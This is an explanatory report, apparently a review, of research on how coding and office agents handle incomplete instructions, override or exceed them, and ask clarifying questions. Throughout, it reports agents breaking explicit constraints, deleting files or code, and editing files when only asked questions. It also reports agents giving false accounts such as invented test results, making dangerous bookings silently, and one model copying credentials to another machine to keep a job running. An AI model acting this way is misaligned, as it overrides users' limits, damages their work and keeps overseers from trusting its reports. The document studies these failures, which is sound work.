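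Only ten of these failures came from excessive obedience, perhaps because the prompt warned the agents that the user could be wrong. More often, the agents had the evidence but didn't use it. Most of the breakdowns came from the small models. Among the larger models' 82 failures, at least 68 involved mishandled evidence.

Agents can also keep a user's mistake when the user makes it directly in the code. In *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user changed the code while the agent was working on it. The edits looked plausible but conflicted with the task. They lowered the success rate by an average of 7.7 percentage points across nine models, and 63.3% of the failed runs still contained the user's conflicting code. The drop was only 1.3 points for GPT 5.5 and 1.8 for Claude Opus 4.8, but 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B.

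TiGanEval reports no results for Claude or Gemini models, or for OpenAI models newer than GPT-5.6. Newer models may well do better, judging by a simpler test in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In one of its tasks, the user asks an agent to delete a folder and says it is empty, but the folder's record shows that it contains one item. Across 16 such tasks, 27 earlier agents went ahead with the request in 28% of runs, while Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never did.

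The user's remark that the folder was empty made the earlier agents more careful. Without it, they deleted the folder in 67% of runs. A user may want to delete a folder with something in it, so this isn't necessarily an error, but it suggests that agents check an assumption more readily when the user states it. The user with the payment problem would have helped the agent by writing "the timed-out payments failed, so retry them".

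The test by Zhao and colleagues doesn't show that the newest models would do well on TiGanEval, because a single number in a record can refute the claim that a folder is empty, whereas Marek's agent had to work out a rule from several recorded runs. Looking also didn't help in their test when a search returned only the first of two matching records and gave no sign of the other. The three newest models then acted on the first record in 93% to 100% of runs.

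### How often this happens in real work

Liu and colleagues had people read 100 real sessions between users and coding agents to find out how common incomplete instructions are. In 56 of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. The readers also judged that 52% of the useful requirements users added later in those sessions could have been inferred before the users stated them.

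The paper's abstract says the agent could have inferred these requirements "from the project", but the readers also counted errors and results as evidence when they had appeared only after the work began. The readers could also see how each session turned out, and a requirement tends to look obvious once somebody has stated it. For both reasons, 52% is probably an upper limit on what a careful agent could have known at the start. By the same count, nearly half of the later requirements could not have been inferred, so the agent still needed the user for those.

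The sessions come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. Baumann and colleagues warn that these developers are early adopters and may not resemble other users.

Ruan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on TiGanEval, did a similar count on 100 longer sessions from the same collection. They judged the first instruction incomplete, incorrect or both in 47 sessions. In 22 of those 47 (46.8%), the agent carried out the instruction as given. In 16 (34.0%), it asked for clarification but stayed within the user's mistaken view of the problem, as an agent does when it asks which version of the package to reinstall. In only nine (19.1%) did it find the gap and act on it. The sample is small, but it suggests that asking more questions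 would not be enough, because many of the questions agents already ask are based on the user's mistake.

### Are instructions only evidence?

Liu and colleagues argue that an agent should treat an instruction as evidence of what the user needs, not as the objective itself. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed an earlier version of this idea in *Inverse Reward Design*. They proposed that a machine should treat the goal its designer wrote down as an observation about what the designer wants, because designers can't foresee every situation.

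Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out when this pays. A human gives an order o, and a robot either obeys or takes another action a. The robot's advantage over plain obedience is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R(a) - R(o)]$$

where R is the value to the human and the expectation is the average over possible situations. If the human sometimes gives orders that don't serve their own preferences, a robot that correctly infers those preferences from the orders does better on average than one that always obeys. It has to disobey sometimes to gain anything. But if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about, it may do better to obey.

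The proof assumes that the human knows what they want, so it doesn't apply directly to a user who lacks part of the requirements. TiGanEval provides evidence on that case, and it favours inferring what is missing. All eight models in the table did better as evidence-seeking agents than as literal ones at every delivery. When an assistant follows an incomplete instruction literally, the user also discovers each fault only after it causes a problem.

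The benchmark is much less informative about the risk of inferring too much, because it checks only five requirements fixed in advance. Suppose the agent in the payment example also refunds every customer who was charged twice last year. The owner might be grateful, or might already have settled those cases by hand and now pay twice. The agent would lose points only if the refunds broke one of the five requirements. Every incomplete instruction in the benchmark also leaves out something important, so an agent is never penalized for assuming that there is more to find. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) directly measures the damage that agents can do when they go beyond the request.

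Some of the true requirements are also conventions that an owner might want to change. Marek wants one number that shows how many services comply with their approved settings. According to the project's documentation, the total must include every service on the approved list, even missing ones. That is sensible, but another manager might want to count only running services. Project records show how people have done things so far, which is good but not conclusive evidence of what the owner wants now. An agent that can't tell whether it or the user is missing something also has a reason to defer to the user's method.

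An agent can avoid some of this risk by telling the user what it has found, but TiGanEval checks only the finished project, so the agent gets no credit for telling them. For example, an agent could build a checkout that charges every order exactly once but never tell the owner that timed-out payments usually go through. The owner might then tell support staff to take a second payment by phone whenever a customer reports a timeout.

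## How often do agents override or exceed their instructions?

An agent that acts on its own idea of what the user needs can break an instruction or go beyond it. Suppose the shop owner asks for a one-day cache at the checkout and tells the agent to leave the product pages alone. If the agent speeds up the live lookup instead of adding the cache, it overrides the method she named. If it adds the cache and then redesigns the menu, it exceeds the request. If it caches the product pages too, it breaks an explicit limit.

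### What developers complained about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* is the largest study of such cases in real work, covering 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. About 59% of the sessions took place in a code editor and the rest on the command line.

GPT-5.4 read every session and listed 29,896 possible breakdowns. In a second pass, it checked whether the quoted messages supported each one, and kept 16,118. Many of the rejected cases were based on GPT-5.4's assumptions about how an agent should behave, without any complaint from the developer. Most of the others depended on something missing from the log, such as an edit the agent may have made. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining cases and judged 93% genuine.

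| What went wrong | All breakdowns | In a code editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent broke a developer's constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Agent misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Agent misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Agent wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Agent misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
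| Agent went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |

(One breakdown can fall under several headings, so the columns add up to more than 100%.)

These percentages are shares of visible breakdowns, not of all instructions, so the 38.33% figure doesn't measure how often agents break instructions.

In the last two columns, constraint violations make up half of the breakdowns on the command line but only a third in code editors. By a rough measure, though, agents broke constraints less often on the command line, because sessions there had about five breakdowns per 100 user messages, compared with about 13 in editors. Multiplying each rate by its share gives roughly 2.5 constraint violations per 100 messages on the command line and 4.3 in editors, even though a single command-line message often starts more work.

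Between February 2025 and April 2026, constraint violations grew as a share of breakdowns, but breakdowns per message fell, so the growing share doesn't show that agents became less obedient.

The violations range from irritating to serious. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, one turned a minimal database change into a full migration, and others ran destructive commands without permission. The label is meant for explicit constraints, but one of the researchers' examples involves a constraint the agent should have inferred. In that case, the agent's changes to a login system destroyed user data.

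Few of these cases clearly involve an agent overriding an instruction because it preferred its own method. For 73.68% of the constraint violations, the recorded cause is a failure to follow a clearly received instruction, which hardly explains why they happened. Another 4.91% are attributed to "default-driven override", in which the agent followed its usual practice instead of what the developer had asked for. For example, an agent added checks for unusual inputs to a script that the developer wanted kept minimal. These violations make up about 1.9% of all breakdowns, and the share attributed to this cause rises to 2.44% when other kinds of breakdown are included. The true share could be higher, because it is often unclear from a log why an agent did something, and the model's labels for causes matched the experts' in only 72% of the cases the experts checked.

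Agents that went beyond the request often treated a question as permission to make changes. One developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent assumed this was a mistake and changed the format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape.

In 90.50% of the breakdowns, the developer lost only time and trust. Only 11 breakdowns caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those the agent had done something the developer had explicitly reserved for themselves or had not authorised. The number is low partly because developers intervened. Among the breakdowns whose logs show a fix, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49% of cases and without prompting in 2.99%.

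The logs don't include failures that nobody noticed or that the developer undid without comment. Developers are likely to complain about a broken rule but may fix a small bug without mentioning it, so constraint violations probably make up less than 38% of all failures, unless silent overrides are very common.

### How often users object

In the September 2026 version of SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues counted how often Claude Code users objected to the agent. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46%. They did one or the other in 50.2% of turns.

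Pushback includes rejecting the work, reporting that something is broken, and making corrections that add information missing from the request, so these figures don't mean that agents disobey half the time. If the shop owner sees the finished cache and writes "make it an hour instead", that could count as pushback even though the agent did exactly what she asked.

Some interruptions stop an agent from doing the wrong thing. One user asked for an update to a project's README file, and when the agent began running installation commands, the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. But in 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to present a plan and ask to start work, which accounts for only 0.1% of all actions. The agent hadn't built anything yet in those turns, so the user may have just disliked the plan.

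The measured rate of objections depends heavily on what counts as one. In the first release of SWE-chat, users pushed back on 41% of turns. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* took most of its command-line sessions from that release, but found only about five breakdowns per 100 command-line messages. It counts each breakdown once, however many messages the developer needs to resolve it, and excludes cases where the user only adds a new request.

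### With or without telling the user

A developer who reads "I did not cache stock for a day" can object immediately. The session logs give some idea of how often developers don't get such a message. In 27.56% of the breakdowns where the agent misreported its work, it had also broken a constraint, and it often claimed to have met a condition that it hadn't. These cases make up about one in six constraint violations. The other five in six weren't necessarily disclosed, because an agent can leave a violation out of its report without writing anything false.

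An experiment can separate the two more cleanly. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that handle office requests, such as booking a tour for a client, by clicking through web pages. In one test, the user asked the agent to handle a booking and noted that the booking would exceed a limit, usually a budget. The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with and without extended reasoning.

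| Result | Without extended reasoning (141 runs) | With extended reasoning (135 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeded the limit and named it in its final message | 38.3% | 23.7% |
| Agent exceeded the limit and did not name it there | 22.7% | 14.8% |
| Total over the limit | 61.0% | 38.5% |

When the agent exceeded the limit, it usually said so. In one run, it booked a £120 climbing course for a child with £105 of credit, and only afterwards told the user about "a £15 shortfall to sort out".

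Whether this is disobedience is debatable. The user asked for the booking and pointed out the limit in the same message, and the agent couldn't make the booking and stay within the limit. It seems to have treated the budget as negotiable, as many human assistants would for £15. When the user's note described a danger to the client rather than a budget limit, such as a hot tub too hot for a pregnant guest, the same model went ahead in only 7.8% of runs without extended reasoning and 1.5% with it.

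The agent was much less open about problems that the user hadn't mentioned. In the main experiment, an agent could notice the danger only by combining information from two pages. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made the dangerous booking without telling anyone about the danger in 76.7% of runs, and with a warning in 1.3%. With extended reasoning, the figures were 50.3% and 1.6%. In at least 63% of the dangerous bookings made with extended reasoning, the agent had written down the conflict in its reasoning before confirming.

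Other models behave differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never made a dangerous booking in the main experiment, and GPT-6.1 Sol, at its lowest reasoning effort, made one in 3.6% of runs. Zhou and colleagues gave the budget test to only one DeepSeek model, so its results don't apply to agents in general.

An agent can also achieve the right outcome while breaking the user's instructions about how to reach it. Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026), in *MultiVerse*, tested twelve models on errands in simulated services such as email, calendars and payments. Half of the tasks include instructions about how to do the job. In one errand, the agent has to reply to the user's husband by email about moving a family dinner, then text him to check his email. If it moves the dinner but forgets the text, it achieves the outcome but breaks an instruction.

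Of the failed attempts at tasks with such instructions, 30.6% failed only because the agent broke an instruction. These attempts passed every check on the outcome and the final report, so most benchmarks would have counted them as successes. Checking the outcome therefore misses many violations. But 30.6% is not the rate at which agents ignore instructions, because it is a share of failed attempts, and the task writers had added instructions specifically to make a strong model fail.

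How often agents broke an instruction depended on its kind. The model with the fewest violations of each kind broke 1.8% of instructions about the order of steps and 10.0% of those about procedure, such as not making redundant tool calls. A user will notice a report in the wrong format, but would have to read the log to discover that the agent had ignored a procedure. Yang and colleagues didn't separate the agents that admitted a violation from those that didn't.

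### When a question becomes an order

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) systematically tested the pattern that the landscape slide illustrates. Lim and Neo took 100 real sessions from SWE-chat, cut each off partway through, and had another model continue as the user. In one scenario, the user asked only "how" and "why" questions for up to three exchanges and never requested a change.

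Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. The models usually made these edits openly. When a user asked how feasible something was, DeepSeek replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." Kimi K3 responded to two critical questions about a design by agreeing with the user and editing three files, and its edits included a change that neither question had mentioned.

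A language model judged whether the agents had edited anything, and a person checked ten of the sessions without seeing its verdicts. They agreed on seven. In the other three, the agent edited only comments, documentation or notes, which the person considered too trivial to count. Applying the person's standard to every session would lower the total for the three models from 52 of 300 sessions to roughly 29, though that estimate rests on very few cases. Lim and Neo defend the stricter count because their definition covers every edit. Their position is reasonable, since somebody who asks a question doesn't expect any file to change, although a reworded comment does little harm.

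Some of the edits may have been welcome. In all 100 original sessions, the agent had written all the code, and a developer who works that way may well ask "is there a better way to do this?" as a polite request for a change. In one run, Kimi K3 wrote that the question "might be inviting a solution" and then edited the file. It could have described the solution and offered to build it, which would have required one short reply from the user.

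Across this scenario and two others, the three models rarely overreached badly. They averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10 for how far an agent went past its instructions and how much that mattered, and about seven in ten sessions received the lowest score. In one of the other scenarios, adding an explicit written prohibition stopped two of the models completely, but Kimi K3 still broke it in 13 of 100 sessions.

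### Damaged files and developers' own reports

Rare cases can still be serious, and people tend to publish the serious ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. In 56 of the reports the agent failed to follow an instruction, and in 50 it understood the task but applied it too widely. One agent had permission to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all of the project's code.

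Agents sometimes break an instruction because they no longer have it. In 28 of the 56 reports, the instruction had dropped out of the text the model was working from, because the harness shortens the history of a long session. The shop owner might write "never touch the order history" in the morning, and by the afternoon the agent no longer has that sentence. It then breaks the rule without saying so, because it has no record of the rule. A harness that preserved such instructions might solve this problem, but a more obedient model wouldn't.

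The reports also show that users can't rely on the agent to tell them about the damage. Where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and recognised the damage and apologised in 21%. In the remaining 11%, it gave a false account, for example by inventing test results. Zhong and colleagues call this lying, though an incident report doesn't show whether the model intended to deceive.

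Most users in these reports noticed the damage at once, which is to be expected because unnoticed damage doesn't get reported. Dramatic losses are also more likely to appear in the collection than small ones, and nobody knows how many sessions ended without damage. The 290 cases are therefore useful for finding causes, but not for estimating how often an ordinary user will lose a file.

Lim and Neo quote three AI developers' accounts of overeager behaviour in their own models. Developers see far more sessions than outside researchers do. Moonshot AI reports "excessive proactiveness" in Kimi K3, which sometimes makes unexpected decisions when it meets a small obstacle or an ambiguous request. This fits Kimi K3's high rate of edits in the questions test. Anthropic describes "rare instances of attempts to circumvent restrictions" by Claude Mythos 5 while pursuing a user's goal. OpenAI found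 that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exceeded its authorisation to keep a task running. In one case, the user had asked it only to keep a job alive, and it copied access credentials to another machine to restart the job.

Anthropic and OpenAI found these cases by monitoring internal use of their own models. The records are private, so outsiders can't check what "rare" means or compare the two companies' cases.

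### Which rates can be compared

The most reliable comparisons are between agents that faced the same situations under the same scoring rules. *Overeager Coding Agents* used 500 scenarios in which a harmless request puts the agent near something it should leave alone. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains rubbish and the only copy of a company's passwords. The agent exceeds its instructions if it deletes the passwords.

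| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

All three models went out of bounds least often in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. Its agents completed slightly more of the tasks than agents in the other harnesses, so they did not stay in bounds simply by doing less, although the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of bounds most often of the three models in Claude Code and least often in Codex CLI, so how the models rank depends on the harness used to test them. The harness also mattered in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, where pressure to finish led agents to break more rules.

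Small differences mean little even in these results, because a person who reviewed 50 of the runs agreed with only 76% of the violations that the automatic rules had flagged. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario, which is also among the most common sources of reported violations.

The choice of scenarios can change the size of an effect. On 76 hand-picked scenarios, removing a paragraph that stated what the agent was allowed to touch raised GLM-4.6's rate in Claude Code from 0% to 17.1%. In the larger set, where other features also varied, the same change made a difference of only 2.6 percentage points. Developers should expect the benefit of stating the scope to be closer to the smaller figure, unless their task resembles the hand-picked scenarios.

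Comparisons between studies are much weaker. In UnderSpecBench, agents did too much in 24.9% to 44.4% of runs, but most of its instructions were deliberately vague, so these rates can't be compared with the 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rates from real sessions also differ. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* found about 18 misreports of the agent's work per 100 sessions. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis of SWE-chat by the research organisation Transluce, which found that agents oversold their success in only 1.8% of sessions. Differences between users can't explain a tenfold gap. Most likely, the two groups used different criteria for deciding when a false claim of success was misleading rather than mistaken.

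None of these studies gives a true rate of overriding, because none counts both the instructions users gave and the ones agents followed. The closest figure is the rough estimate of 2.5 to 4.3 constraint violations per 100 messages. It comes from early adopters using agents that are now mostly outdated, and leaves out every override the developer didn't notice.

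## How often do agents stop to ask, and what does it cost the user?

An agent can avoid overriding an instruction by asking about it first, but then someone has to stop and answer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has by far the largest set of usage records on this. It compares questions and interruptions across 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

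### What Claude Code stopped for

Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Both became more frequent as tasks got more complex, but the questions increased faster. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience. Those with about ten sessions interrupted in 5% of turns (a turn is the agent's work in response to one message), and more experienced users in around 9%. The share of sessions in which users let the agent act without approving each step also rose, from roughly 20% to over 40%. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the agent and stepping in when necessary, instead of checking every action in advance. They may also take on harder tasks, which need more input.

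To find the reasons for stops and interruptions, Anthropic had Claude analyse 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
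| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops clearly concern an underspecified instruction. Asking the user to choose between approaches can also be a clarifying question, if the user has a reason to care which one the agent takes. The shop owner would care whether checkout reads a day-old copy or the live stock count, but probably not which of two equivalent code libraries does the reading. Anthropic's later *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and which approach to take, but only 20% of those about how to carry it out.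 So questions about the approach tend to be about decisions that users usually make anyway.

In the other stops, the agent may ask for a missing password, which only the user can supply. A request for approval may be no more than "Shall I start?" A request for test results can take the user the most work, because they may have to run the program and describe what happened.

Users' reasons for interrupting also suggest questions the agent should have asked. When a user interrupts to supply missing context, the agent could sometimes have asked for it before starting work, though in other cases it would not have been clear to either of them that the context mattered.

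None of this shows that Claude Code stopped at the right moments. Anthropic warns that it may ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect how often it stops. Claude assigned the labels for complexity and reasons, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the conversations by hand. The records cover only one product, used mostly for software, in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so agents built on other models may ask less. In UnderSpecBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked far more often than the two other models in the same harness.

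By contrast, Baumann and colleagues conclude from SWE-chat, an independent set of records, that agents "rarely stop to ask" for clarification, although most of their data also comes from Claude Code. The two descriptions can both be true because users interrupt so rarely that an agent could ask more often than users interrupt and still complete the great majority of turns without asking. Neither source measures how often a question was needed.

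### What an interruption costs a person

When an agent stops to ask a question, the user has to notice it, read it, recall enough of the job to understand it, and decide on an answer. Then they have to resume whatever they were doing before. If the agent can't continue without the answer, the job also stops until the user replies.

An agent's question can delay the work for much longer than the user takes to answer it. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, so the user is often still at the screen. But the longest 0.1% of turns had grown to more than 45 minutes by January 2026, and few people will watch an agent for that long. Suppose the shop owner starts a job just before an hour-long meeting, and the agent asks about the cache two minutes later. Her answer takes ten seconds, but the work has stopped for 58 minutes. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much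 harm a wrong guess would have done.

Psychologists and designers of computer systems measured other effects of interruptions long before coding agents existed. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people, mostly German university students, play a personnel manager with a backlog of emails. Each person answered one set of twelve emails without interruption. During two other sets of twelve, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes with a question. The questions were about staffing in one set and unrelated matters in the other, such as the number of hot dogs needed for 240 employees.

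| Average result | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Stress (scale to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (scale to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (scale to 20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

People finished the emails faster when the supervisor kept interrupting, and they made no more errors, though they tended to write slightly less. The first row leaves out the minutes spent answering the supervisor, so it doesn't show that interruptions save time overall. Mark and colleagues suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose, and that this makes them more stressed. Questions on the same topic were no less disruptive than unrelated ones, so an agent's question may disrupt users even when it concerns a project they are already working on.

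The timing of the interruption matters more. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people short tasks, such as adding up four-digit numbers or answering questions about a passage. Sometimes a side task of about 20 seconds appeared, in which they chose a headline for a news summary or decided whether to trade shares. Half the participants got the side tasks in the middle of a main task and the other half between main tasks. The workload was the same for both groups, but those interrupted in the middle took 3% to 27% longer over the tasks, made twice as many errors and reported 31% to 106% more annoyance.

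Mark and colleagues found no such loss of time, perhaps because their participants could save some by writing shorter emails. People doing a sum can't shorten it, and if they lose track halfway through, they have to start again. Even a five-second interruption can slow people down. According to Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009), Helen Hodgetts and Dylan Jones of Cardiff University found that people interrupted for that long during a simple seven-step computer task took longer than normal over the next step.

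These results favour asking at the start, while the user is still thinking about the job. The cheaper models in SWE-Clar also did better when they asked everything before programming. But some gaps appear only during the work, when the user may be busy with something else that the agent can't see. Bailey and Konstan recommend holding a message back until the person finishes a task, often a wait of only a few seconds. Benchmarks don't measure how much a question interrupts the user. Ask-F1, for example, penalises a needless question equally whether it reaches the user at a natural break or in the middle of a calculation.

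### Assistants that speak up unasked

Some researchers have tested when AI assistants should interrupt, but mainly with assistants that offer unrequested help. Developers can ignore an unrequested suggestion, but they need to answer a clarifying question. The developers in these studies are also still writing much of the code themselves. The results are useful for judging when people tolerate an interruption, but not for judging whether a question is worth asking.

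*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) compared three designs for an AI programming assistant. Each of the 18 participants completed a programming task with every design. The first assistant responded only to the user's prompts and code comments. The second also sent chat messages and edited the code without being asked. The third did the same, but also showed its own cursor in the code and let participants open side conversations about particular lines.

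On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the first design 1.6 for disruption, the second 4.6 and the third 3.8. Making the assistant visible may have helped, but the difference between the second and third designs could be due to chance. Participants took an average of 34.5 seconds to make sense of a reply with the first design and about 19 seconds with the other two, but total task times didn't differ significantly between the designs.

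The two assistants that took the initiative intervened 398 times. Participants used 53.3% of these interventions, ignored or missed 34.7%, and were disrupted by 12.1%. Help was most welcome after a change of several lines or after the participant had run the program, when there was something new to discuss. It was least welcome when the assistant assumed that a participant who had stopped typing was free. These participants were often thinking hard, and they preferred to ask for help themselves once they were sure they were stuck. In one exchange, the assistant asked who should write a line of code, and when the participant offered to, it replied "Great I'll do it" and wrote the line.

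In the study by Pu and colleagues, people rarely found help with debugging disruptive. It made up 26% of interactions but only four of the 55 disruptions. The paper says that most disruptions came while people were writing planned code. That stage had 18, more than any other, but it also accounted for 38% of interactions, so disruptions were not unusually frequent there. Most of the rest came while participants were planning, studying or rearranging code.

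*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) is a field study of 15 professional developers doing their own work for five days. An assistant in their code editor made 229 unprompted suggestions for improving their code's quality. Developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that appeared after a commit, when a programmer records a finished piece of work. They dismissed 62% of those that appeared just after they had turned down an edit by the AI. Developers may be less receptive to a suggestion when they have just rejected an edit, or the suggestions may have been no better than the rejected edits.

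Developers took 45.4 seconds to interpret a well-timed suggestion, compared with 101.4 seconds for an answer they had requested. Kuo and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, but developers probably also ask for help with harder things than tidying code. Two of the four researchers work for JetBrains, which makes the editor used in the study, and the study's five days were too short to show whether developers would tire of the suggestions.

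The assistant could also step in when a developer's request was ambiguous, for example when the developer asked for a fix without describing the error. This is close to a situation in which an agent should ask, but the assistant offered guidance and suggestions for better code instead of simply asking for the missing details. So even this part of the study doesn't test clarifying questions.

### How people respond to clarifying questions

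People will answer many questions if the questions help them find what they want. In an online experiment with a product search system, *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) found that users answered 11 to 21 questions on average. Most continued until they reached the product, but some stopped because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. Between 66% and 84% of users found the system helpful.

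However, 12% to 17% of their answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for. Simulated users with a complete specification make far fewer mistakes of this kind. If 15% of a real user's answers were wrong, and the errors were independent, an agent that asked four questions would get four correct answers only 52% of the time (0.85⁴). Programmers may know their projects better than these users knew the products, so the 52% figure is only an illustration.

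The quality of the question also affects satisfaction. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024), a study of search systems, found that specific questions worked better than generic ones and that clarification helped most with short, ambiguous queries. In web-search records, *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) found 16.6% less dissatisfaction in sessions where people used the clarifying options than across the search engine as a whole. But those people had chosen to use the options, and the paper cautions that the comparison isn't fully representative. A search engine also shows its results alongside the question, so users can ignore the question without losing anything.

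*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on chat assistants. In the experiment, 180 people each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of each person's three recommendations broke a requirement stated in the task. Participants could accept a recommendation unchanged or mark the parts they wanted changed.

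| Average result | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Time spent evaluating it | 81.0 s | 60.4 s |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (scale to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness and said answering them took little effort. The recommendations also suited them better, since the share of cases in which they requested a change for reasons of taste fell from 19% to 11%. But people checked the recommendations less and accepted them more readily in general, without getting noticeably better at telling good ones from bad. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and flawed recommendations barely changed, from 22 percentage points without questions to 24 with them.

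Participants were more likely to accept a recommendation containing an error when the error concerned a topic the assistant had asked them about. In one task, the user needs a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asks whether they would rather install it themselves, then recommends a self-installed lock that takes two weeks to arrive. Participants accepted 60% of recommendations with this kind of error, compared with 43% when the error concerned a topic the assistant hadn't raised. They may have felt that the topic was settled once they had discussed it, or the recommendation may have looked right because it reflected their choice. Zheng and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations.

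The same thing could happen at the shop. If the agent asks how often the stock copy should refresh and the owner answers "every hour", she may assume that the agent has dealt with overselling and not check. A good question would mention overselling, as in the example at the beginning, so that she decides whether the risk is acceptable when she chooses how often to refresh.

Participants who answered questions spent about 46 seconds less reading and evaluating each recommendation, but that doesn't include the time they took to answer, so the net effect is unknown. Zheng and colleagues also fixed the number of questions at two, so we don't know how people would have felt about many more questions. Few user studies of clarifying questions measure how much time users lose. In *Curiosity by Design* (2025), for example, computing students compared pairs of clarifying questions written by two versions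 of a coding assistant and rated their quality, but they weren't doing a task that the questions could delay.

### Users who want fewer questions

Many developers say they want agents to ask. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. When asked at which points an agent should check in, 57% chose ambiguous instructions and 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. Among those who had to step in because an agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted it to pause over ambiguous instructions, compared with 40% of the others.

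More than two in five of the developers surveyed didn't choose ambiguous instructions. The survey doesn't include their reasons, but they may prefer to correct a wrong guess afterwards. The respondents were volunteers, mostly in the United States, who described their habits from memory.

Requests that come too often may get less attention. In the same survey, 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one kind of agent action, such as internet access or a destructive command, without looking closely. Developers who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were also more likely to approve code they didn't fully understand, though the correlation is weak (0.22) and Wu, Wermke and colleagues can't tell which causes the other. Approval requests differ from clarifying questions, but both take up the user's attention.

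Some users tell the agent to stop asking. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* counts it as a broken constraint when the agent asks anyway, but doesn't report how often developers give this instruction. How often they use Claude Code's automatic approval setting would be a poor estimate, because the setting removes requests for permission but doesn't stop the agent from asking what the user wants.

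An instruction to stop asking can itself be unclear. If the shop owner has approved five harmless file edits in a row and writes "stop asking and just do it", she probably wants no more requests for permission to edit files. She is unlikely to want the agent to guess which of two backups to delete.

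## When should an agent ask, warn or simply proceed?

A user who writes "stop asking" has given a general instruction, but the agent still has to decide whether to ask its next question. Its decision depends largely on its training, and OpenAI and Anthropic both publish how they want their models to behave.

### What developers tell their models

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. It has five core values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the change was made because models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover.

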